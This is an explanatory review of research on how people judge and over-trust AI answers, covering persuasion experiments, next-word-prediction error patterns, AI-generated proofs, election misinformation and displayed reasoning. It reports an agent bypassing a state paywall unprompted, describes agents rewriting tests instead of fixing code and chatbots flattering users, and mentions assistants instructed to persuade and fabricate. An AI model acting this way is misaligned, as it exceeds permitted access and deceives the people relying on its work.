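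Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach alone. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Following the assistant also doesn't show that people had stopped thinking. GPT-4o was a capable model, and participants weren't warned that hidden instructions would make it wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

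The assistant raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with the assistant were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, but their accuracy across both kinds of trial was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that AI users in another experiment were highly confident both when their answers were right and when they were wrong.

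In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made everyone less accurate, but there was no clear sign that it made them less selective about which advice they followed. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its errors.

### What feedback teaches

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave encouraged 238 of 450 participants to take care by giving them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows how often participants followed the assistant after consulting it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

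| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.31 |
| Payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 |

This is a large and useful improvement. Participants accepted slightly more of the right advice while rejecting twice as much of the wrong advice, so they had not simply become warier. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of the payment and the feedback, because everyone got both or neither. The participants who got both also became better at the puzzles, solving 64% without the assistant, compared with 42% in the other group, so they may have caught its errors mainly by working out the answers. Their accuracy still fell to 46% when the assistant was set to be wrong.

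In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. Only some students were given the correct answer after each conversation. The researchers told all students in the instructions that the assistant might not always be correct.

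The next table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In Experiments 1 and 2, that conversation was about a question the student had been very unsure of, and the assistant was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, the student had been 95% confident, on average, in a correct answer, so the assistant was always wrong.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
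|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback (Experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Students in Experiment 2 rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken somewhat more often than the consistently right one, but they were just as ready to take its advice. Jones and colleagues also found that trust mostly began high and fell when people saw evidence of errors.

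Feedback taught the students how far to trust the assistant in general, but not which of its answers to trust. In Experiment 3, after four good answers, the assistant persuaded two thirds of the students to give up something they knew. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, it persuaded students 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, so they showed no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The students were right on 51% of these questions before the conversation and 47% after it.

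Unlike a typical chatbot, the assistant was instructed to persuade people, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary use misleads them. The comparison with human advisers is more informative because they had the same instructions. In a fourth experiment, with feedback, an assistant based on GPT-5 succeeded in persuading people in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. The assistant's messages were about four times as long, which may have helped it, given what Steyvers and colleagues found about length.

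Knowing the subject did protect people. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that people who were 50% sure of their original answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. Among people who were 90% sure, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, mainly because those who were confident and correct were harder to mislead. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked such knowledge, and so do many people who consult a chatbot, since that is often why they are asking. A short explanation of how language models work doesn't teach these people the subject or give them feedback on past answers, so it can help them only by pointing them to better cues than length.

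## What do "next-word predictor" and "stochastic parrot" tell a user about failures?

An explanation of how language models work could give users a better cue than the length of an answer, but only if it helps them predict which answers will be wrong. Describing a model as a "next-word predictor" leads to some such predictions, and researchers have tested them. The "stochastic parrot" description is harder to test, partly because the phrase suggests something that the people who coined it did not argue.

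### Training, output and computation

"It just predicts the next word" can be a claim about how developers trained the model or about how the software produces a reply, one token at a time. Both claims are true, though incomplete. People who stress "just" usually also mean that the model picks each word by a shallow method, such as recalling which words tend to follow which. That doesn't follow from either of the first two claims.

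A user can't tell how a program chooses each token from the fact that it outputs one token at a time. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats each chess move as a token and a whole game as a sentence. A program that writes out a game one move at a time may have memorized games from a book, or it may search many moves ahead before each choice, and the output has the same format either way. The formula that multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is an identity of probability theory that holds for any source of text, including a human author.

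Training a model to predict the next word also doesn't determine how it makes the prediction. If the text so far is "351 times 373 is", training rewards the model for giving a high probability to 130,923, whatever method it uses. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a large model could in principle store every product. There are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to store, so a model could predict all those products only by some form of multiplication. The same objective can therefore produce a lookup table for one task and a working procedure for another, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which one a model uses.

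Knowing how a system was trained can still be a good guide to its behaviour, even when it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again, do better on tests of spatial memory than related scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. A biologist could predict this without knowing anything about the birds' brains. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Embers of Autoregression* to introduce the same approach to language models. (Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.) The researchers worked out what mistakes to expect from a system shaped by next-word prediction on internet text, then looked for those mistakes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

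### Why improbable answers should be harder

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. A model that continues a text is looking for the output that is most probable given the input, and

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question. The second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question.

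For some tasks, the second term should make no difference. The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one correct decoding. The fit is perfect for that decoding and zero for all others, however common the sentence is. But a model learns the cipher imperfectly from examples, so it gives some small probability to decodings that are nearly right. How common each candidate is can then affect which one the model produces.

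One of the test sentences, once decoded, ends with the odd phrase "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a model puts the chance of seeing "bjy" at 90% if the word is "owl" and at 1% if it is "own". Suppose too that "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{own} \mid \text{bjy})}{P(\text{owl} \mid \text{bjy})} = \frac{0.01}{0.90} \times 1000 \approx 11$$

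The model would favour the wrong word by 11 to 1 even though it had learned the cipher quite well. GPT-4 did write "own". McCoy and colleagues add that a model need not carry out any such calculation. They predict that its errors will look as if it did, and they leave open how it computes its answers.

To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news service, made less probable versions by substituting unlikely words, and made even less probable ones by shuffling the words. They checked that the coded messages in the three sets were about equally improbable, so that only the probability of the answers differed. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

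In a second, more demanding test, the researchers changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely word, as with "owl". Both models restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one. Many theories could explain why odd sentences are harder, but far fewer could predict which wrong word the models would give.

The same reasoning implies that models should do worse at rare tasks, because their training data contains fewer examples of them. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that would be about equally hard for a person who knew the procedure.

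| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 76% (shift of 3) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Form an acronym | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Apply a formula | 33% (multiply by 9/5, add 32) | 0% (multiply by 7/5, add 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Julius Caesar used the shift of 3. Sorting numbers is a useful check because ascending and descending order appear about equally often on web pages. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so running a list backwards is not hard in itself. Frequency explains less well why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with the shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the public collection of web text that the researchers used to estimate frequency. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different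 mix of documents.

When a model has learned a task poorly, it produces the most common text even if that text doesn't fit the question. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence about a doctor of humanities, written in a cipher that shifts each letter by 10 places, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

The researchers used tasks meant to be hard for language models and simple prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step work. This is a fair way to test their claim that one task is harder than another for a language model. It would be poor evidence that models can't decode ciphers, and the researchers say explicitly that they aren't arguing this.

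### Reasoning models and programming agents

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early test of whether further training would remove the effect. OpenAI had trained it by trial and reward to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Its worst score was close to GPT-4's best, but the gap between probable and improbable answers was as wide as before.

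The penalty for rare tasks shrank much more. o1 formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. A gap between rare and common tasks reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". o1 also used many more tokens in its hidden chain of thought for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, but it got nearly all of both right, so a user would notice only a longer wait. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a model without o1's special training, also did better on more probable text, giving more exactly correct answers for natural text than for random text in a cipher with a shift of 12.

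More recently, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems in Python and in five languages that people invented as curiosities. The best models solved all the problems in Python, but only between 0% and 11% in the other languages. GitHub, the code-sharing site, hosts at least 340 times as many Python projects as projects in any of the five. The result supports the claim that rare tasks are harder, but it is a less clean test than the ciphers. One of the languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and human programmers find it painful too. Sharma and Chopra accept that rarity and deliberate awkwardness both contribute.

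Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave models the tools programmers have, including a place to run their code and see what happened. The next table combines results from the two papers for one model, GPT-5.4.

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Brainfuck problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Wrote one answer, without tools | 2 |
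| Revised its answer up to five times after seeing test results | 5 |
| Worked as an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Worked as an agent, free to write Python programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

The agents wrote Python without being told to. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program that failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a working Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters. In a sense this supports the next-word account, since the model did best by turning a rare task into a common one. But a user relying only on this account would have expected failure on nearly every problem, whereas GPT-5.4 with tools failed on only one.

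Users also could not have worked out from this account which product to choose. Six agents, all built on models that learned by predicting text, had average scores ranging from 11% to nearly 100% across four of these languages. On a standard test of ordinary programming, the same six scored within seven percentage points of one another.

### What a user can take from next-word prediction

The explanation is therefore more useful for ranking answers by risk than for estimating how large the risk is. In signal detection terms, it could improve a user's discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't help the user set a criterion, the threshold for accepting an answer, because a model that gets 13% of improbable answers right and one that gets 47% right are both next-word predictors.

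The description "next-word predictor" implies two kinds of error that matter in everyday use. First, the model may fluently invent details. A reference, for example, is an exact and improbable string of names and numbers, and if the model hasn't learned that string well, it will substitute likelier ones. Second, the model may give the usual answer when the user's case is unusual. A tenant whose contract has an odd notice clause may get the notice period that most contracts have. Both predictions are extrapolated from results on ciphers and acronyms, and how large the effect is in ordinary advice from current models is unknown.

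These predictions are hard to use because the user doesn't know the right answer and so can't see that it is improbable. The wrong answer will also tend to look more sensible than the right one. GPT-4 changed a coded statement that the situation at a university levee was "quite deplorable" into one that the situation at the university level was "quite dependable", and a reader checking for plausibility would accept the wrong version and question the correct one. The request itself is a more useful cue. If users know that it is a small variation on a very common one, or that it calls for an exact detail about something obscure, they have a reason to check the answer even before reading it.

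Many errors have causes other than next-word prediction. Training on people's preferences can make a model agree with a mistaken user, a failure that next-word prediction on internet text gives no particular reason to expect. A search tool may return an outdated page, or an agent may make a mistake on step 30 of a long task. McCoy and colleagues (2023) left the later stages of training out of their analysis because they assumed that the much longer pre-training phase did more to shape a model. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-4 but becomes less so as developers put more of their effort into later training.

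### The argument behind the parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is more about meaning and responsibility than error rates. Its premise that training data contain only form comes from a linguistic tradition that treats language as a system of signs, each pairing a form (sounds or letters) with a meaning. To understand each other, people also guess what the speaker knows, believes and wants the listener to recognize. Readers make the same guesses about an author they have never met, and they can't help making them when they read a chatbot's reply. According to Bender, Gebru and colleagues, the model has no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or of the reader, so these guesses don't refer to anything.

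*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that fluency removes the signs that usually warn a reader of errors. It cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his post saying "good morning" into a call to attack people. Clumsier output might have made an official suspect a translation error. The paper also suggests asking whether a system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, which is still a good question for users to ask. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a Canadian case in which a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

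Good performance cannot easily refute the claim that language models lack access to meaning. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues allowed that a model might manipulate form well enough to pass tests meant to require understanding, but doubted that this would show any understanding. They may be right. But if a model could pass any such test without access to meaning, users cannot use that lack of access to predict which tests it will fail, and the claim is little help in deciding whether to accept an answer.

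The paper describes a system that stitches together pieces of language. Such a system produces new sequences all the time, so it can produce a reference to an article that doesn't exist. The word "parrot" instead suggests that the model can only repeat what it has read. A system that only repeated would be safer in this respect, because any reference it gave would have appeared somewhere in its training text. Someone who takes the word literally believes a version of the database theory, and is likely to trust invented details for the same reason. They are also likely to dismiss a correct answer to a question that nobody has answered before.

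### Proofs that nobody had written

Until recently, that last mistake would have done a user very little harm. In October 2026, AI systems solved a large number of open problems in mathematics and computer science. This made it easy to test whether models can only repeat, because an answer to an open problem can't be a copy of a published answer.

One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ for a list of $n$ numbers. After decades without any real improvement, researchers adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent, and used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ points in a network takes about $n^3$ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both hypotheses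 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They report that Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which they then simplified, strengthened and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring fixed overheads, so the interest is theoretical. The argument uses a problem about triangles in a network with two large groups of points and one small group. The task is to decide, for each pair on a given list, whether some point in the small group connects to both members of the pair, which come from different large groups. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast enough method for this would also speed up 3SUM and the shortest-route problem.

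In algebraic terms, the task is to multiply two long, thin tables of numbers and find a few chosen entries of the product. Calculating the entries one by one is slow, and the usual fast methods calculate every entry, even those that aren't needed. Claude's algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities, but did not succeed.

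This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only repeat, or with a crude version of the next-word explanation in which a model always gives the most common answer. The published literature overwhelmingly treated $n^2$ as the limit, so such a model would have given $n^2$.

The other example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even approximating the best solution slightly better than standard methods do is intractable. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof with a certificate in Lean, among results on 372 problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) instead of using the codes that specialists knew. She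 also found that it was so badly written that she needed an AI to read it, and that its citations were often irrelevant. Both "next-word predictor" and "stochastic parrot" lead people to expect good prose with unreliable content, but this proof was correct despite being terribly written.

### How a defender of the parrot can reply

Claude's algorithm combines earlier results. Coppersmith's method was more than forty years old and rested on an identity of Arnold Schönhage's, and the links from the triangle problem to 3SUM were already in print. Combining them is arguably what "stitching together" means, so a defender of "stochastic parrot" can fairly describe the proof that way. But human mathematicians also combine published results, and if doing so can overturn a hypothesis that a whole field relied on, then calling a model a recombiner gives users no reason to expect its answers to be wrong.

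A better reply is that much of the success came from search and checking. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison relays OpenAI's account of how its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took about 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens, and checking the result in Lean took another 17 hours. A comment in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, from the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, describes such successes as patient exploration of possibilities that would exhaust most human mathematicians. The same comment concedes that in an earlier result, OpenAI's model had done this with much less specialized machinery around it than previous systems needed.

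This reply also reconciles the proofs with the finding that improbable answers are harder. If a model has a chance $p$ of finding an improbable answer in one attempt, its chance of finding it at least once in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts is right is more than 99%. But the model's developers benefit only if something can pick out the right attempt from the thousands of wrong ones. In mathematics, proof checkers can do this. Sometimes a person can, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes the counterexample as a list of polynomials that any mathematician can verify by hand.

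Someone asking a chatbot about a rash or a rental contract usually gets one attempt and has no such checker. The proofs are good evidence that a new answer may be right, but they give this person little reason to trust any particular answer. Users can judge an answer better by whether something has checked it than by whether it is original, and neither "next-word predictor" nor "stochastic parrot" draws attention to checking.

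### Lin's minimal model

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin has proposed a replacement for both slogans. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, he argues that each popular account takes something true of language models and treats it as a description of the whole. His "minimal working model" makes four distinctions. He separates the pre-trained model from the product people use, and the full range of text a model could produce from the one sample a user sees. He also separates what the model's weights store from what is in the current conversation and from what the product keeps elsewhere. The fourth distinction is between being able to do a task and being an agent with beliefs and aims.

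The table condenses his diagnosis of the six misconceptions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete, or a stochastic parrot | Base models learn by predicting the next token | Later training, tools and the system around the model |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pre-training teaches it which continuations are likely | Different prompts and settings can draw out unusual text |
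| It only memorizes its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about a user, or nothing | Its weights don't change during use | The product may store conversations and feed them back in |
| Fine-tuning is a filter that someone could remove | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
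| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Doing a task well is different from having beliefs or feelings |

The distinction between model and product predicts failures better than either slogan. It directs attention to whatever made the difference between solving 2 Brainfuck problems and solving 79. Lin cites a similar case in which GPT-4 became 33% to 49% more accurate on factual questions when it was given search results, with no change to the model itself. A user who understood this distinction would ask whether the chatbot had searched for an answer or run any code, which many products show. The account is also consistent with AI producing proofs, since Lin attributes much of AI's originality to searches guided by a reliable evaluator. He expects this to work less well where people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

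Lin's explanation is weaker on the pull towards common answers. He mainly wants to show that bland output isn't inevitable, and his model has no equivalent of the rule that accuracy falls as the right answer becomes less probable. A user could learn all four distinctions and still have no reason to doubt an obscure reference more than the name of a capital city. Adding that rule would be easy, but the explanation is already far longer than "it just predicts the next word", and four distinctions are a lot to keep in mind while reading a reply. Several of his remedies, such as varying the sampling settings or reporting which ones were used, suit researchers and publishers better than the public.

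Lin's paper is a conceptual argument with no data on users. He shows that the slogans lead to mistaken inferences in publishers' AI policies, which is evidence that some people who have thought about the subject have these confusions. Nobody has yet tested whether people who learned his model accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who heard a slogan or no explanation.

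## What does calling a model a reasoning agent lead people to expect?

Lin distinguishes being able to do a task from being an agent with beliefs and aims. The reasoning-agent explanation conflates the two by comparing the model to a thinking person. Current products do work through problems, and many act as if they had goals. The comparison with a person is a bigger problem because it shapes what people expect the model to be able to do and how far they expect its stated reasons to support its answers.

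### Predicting a model from its goal

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do. The observer assumes the system has a goal, works out the sensible way to reach it with the information available, and predicts that the system will do that. People playing against a chess program do this all the time. They assume it wants to keep its queen, so they expect it to move the queen out of danger.

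The method works well on current agents. Someone who asked what a determined programmer would try next could have guessed that Claude Opus 4.6 would turn to Python when its Brainfuck program failed. The reasoning-agent explanation also correctly suggests that a model will do better if it has time to work and can test its attempts. It suggests too that a model might solve a problem nobody has solved before, as AI systems did in October 2026.

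Calling a model a reasoning agent can also help users predict behaviour they don't want. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports one such case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), Anthropic was using the model internally to collect public data for a statistics project. Claude discovered that an old version of a state website would issue an access token, requested one without being asked to, and retrieved vote totals that the state normally charges for. It did not obtain any individual voter's records. Users who think of a model only as a text predictor have no particular reason to worry about giving it a web connection and a loosely worded task, but those who expect it to pursue the task have a reason to tell it which methods are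 off limits.

These predictions depend on the user assuming the right goal. If a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, an agent whose goal is working software will repair the program, but one whose goal is to pass the tests may rewrite the tests instead. Similarly, a chatbot will correct a mistaken user if it aims to be right, but agree if it aims to please. A user who assumes it aims to please will expect the flattery that training on people's preferences can produce. But a user who has heard that the model "is trying to help" will probably assume that the agent's goal is working software and that the chatbot aims to be right. After the fact, users can nearly always find some goal that fits what the model did, which makes the explanation seem more predictive than it was.

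Users don't have to decide whether a model really has goals. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, whether people are right to attribute mental states to AI is one of the central open questions in cognitive science. But telling an agent not to get around paywalls is sensible whatever the answer.

### Theorems and registration deadlines

A person who can prove theorems will usually get simple facts right, or admit they need to look them up. Someone who thinks of a language model as that kind of person will expect the same of it.

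Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes the second interim report, which covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained something inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

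Error rates varied widely around that average. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products answered equally many questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting on the test, includes Anthropic's objection that part of the research used an interface meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had checked Claude's answers through that interface against those on the web and found them comparable.

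The wording of the questions may matter too. The researchers copied their prompts exactly from Google's autocomplete suggestions, and people may tell a chatbot more about their situation than they type into a search box. The 13.9% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often voters would get wrong answers from other sources, such as a relative or an old web page.

The contrast with theorem-proving is less direct than it looks, because a voter gets a quick answer without the long search and proof checking behind the AI proofs. A registration deadline is also a less simple fact than a capital city. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that election rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and the details change with every election cycle. A brilliant mathematician might well not know them but would normally say so, whereas these products sometimes gave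 a specific date that was wrong. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. Errors were frequent, and they often came from websites that were wrong and appeared to have been written with help from AI. Faulty reasoning may not have caused these errors, so a user who thinks of the chatbot as a reasoner might check the logic of its answer and find nothing wrong. Checking whether the information came from an election office would be more useful.

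The next-word explanation does somewhat better here because it identifies exact details about obscure matters as risky. But a voter could not have learned from either explanation that Claude's answers were about three times as likely to be wrong as ChatGPT's.

The same project also made a more controlled comparison by asking four questions in both English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In Spanish, 32% of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. (This 14% counts missing answers and is unrelated to the 14% that were wrong.) A person who knew the rules and spoke both languages would answer equally well in either, so a user who expected the same of a model after a good English answer would have expected too much. A missing answer is less dangerous than a wrong date, because users can usually see that it's missing.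 The comparison doesn't show whether the answers given in Spanish were less accurate.

### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Psychologists who study how people attribute minds distinguish intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from experience, such as fear and pleasure. People can believe a language model has one without the other. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested how each belief relates to whether people take a model's advice.

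The 410 participants, all in the United States, answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. The researchers had taken this advice from earlier participants' answers, so it was about as accurate as the participants were on their own (62.5% against 62.7%). Either before or after this task, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence and ten related to experience. The average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

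When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. They switched more often if they thought ChatGPT was more intelligent, by roughly three percentage points for every ten points on the scale, and slightly less often if they credited it with more experience, such as emotion. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so less reliable on facts.

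People also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. Those who gave higher ratings said they trusted its advice more in general, but they were no more likely to take it. Measuring only trust would have suggested that believing ChatGPT is conscious makes people rely on it more.

Taking the advice did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.1% afterwards, almost exactly what it had been before. There were only two options, so whenever a person and the advice disagreed, one of them was right, and the advice was right only about half the time. The average scores imply that people switched to right advice about 60% of the time and to wrong advice about 57% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The advice-taking measure combines right and wrong advice, so its link with perceived intelligence concerns how readily people accept advice (the criterion) and doesn't show how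 well they tell right advice from wrong (discrimination).

"Reasoning" and "planning" were two of the ten intelligence ratings, but the study measured people's beliefs without changing them, so it can't establish that telling people a model reasons would make them accept more of its answers. People who like new technology may both rate ChatGPT as intelligent and take its advice, without the first causing the second. Colombatto and colleagues did find that intelligence ratings were similar whether people gave them before or after seeing the advice, which makes it less likely that the advice shaped the ratings.

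The correlation is still useful for deciding what to test. Beliefs about a model's intelligence and its capacity for experience were related to advice-taking in opposite directions, so an experiment that strengthens both by making a model seem "more human" could find no effect because the two cancel out. To find out whether either belief changes behaviour, researchers have to randomly assign people to different explanations, as Chen, Kim and colleagues did with their video presenting language models as companions. The effects may also depend on the subject. Colombatto and colleagues note that a capacity for emotion might matter more when people want advice about a relationship than when they ask for the population of Colombia.

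### Judging the reasoning by the verdict

Many products display some of the model's reasoning, and a user who takes it for a person's reasoning might check it as they would a person's argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in such reasoning.

Each of 800 online workers saw one image with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, in some versions, removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added a detail that wasn't in the image or the description. They also made the verdict match the answer in an existing collection of moral judgements for half of the items and contradict it for the other half. Participants said whether they saw an error in the reasoning,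 then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

The last column of the table shows the share of cases in which a person missed the error and rated agreement or trust at least 5.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Missed the error and rated highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | n/a |
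| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, presumably because there is nothing on the page to object to. They were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six real models. Some participants may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, in which case accepting the reasoning wasn't much of a mistake. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors (40.5%, versus 47.0% for neutral wording) but hardly changed their agreement or trust.

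People seem to have judged the reasoning largely by the verdict it reached. Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82. That alone wouldn't show which affects which, but the researchers controlled the verdict, and it made a large difference. Sound reasoning that led to the "wrong" verdict received an average trust rating of 1.97, while reasoning with an invented detail received 3.02 if it led to the "right" one. People also reported errors in 27% of the sound arguments for a wrong verdict but in only 4% of those for a right verdict.

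Judging an AI's reasoning by its verdict can be sensible. If someone already has a firm view of whether an act is wrong, the verdict is good evidence of whether the system's future verdicts will suit them. This approach becomes a problem when people have no view of their own about the answer, because then they can't use the verdict to judge the reasoning and have to examine it directly. The ratings also don't measure reliance, since nobody had to act on the AI's judgement.

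### When the reasoning is on display

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately put people in that position. They showed high-school graduates answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer, another also saw the full reasoning text from the model DeepSeek R1, and another saw the answer with a summary of that text. The table gives the results for these groups, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

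| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| Answer and summary | 65% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, but their figures fit that conclusion poorly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 15 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers only 2 points more often. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though with about 25 people in each group, this could be due to chance. Even with the full reasoning, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

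Users also see an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning text need not reflect the model's internal computation, and they note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the original text. If a summary leaves out a doubtful step, the user faces the kind of gap that Park and colleagues' participants found hardest to notice.

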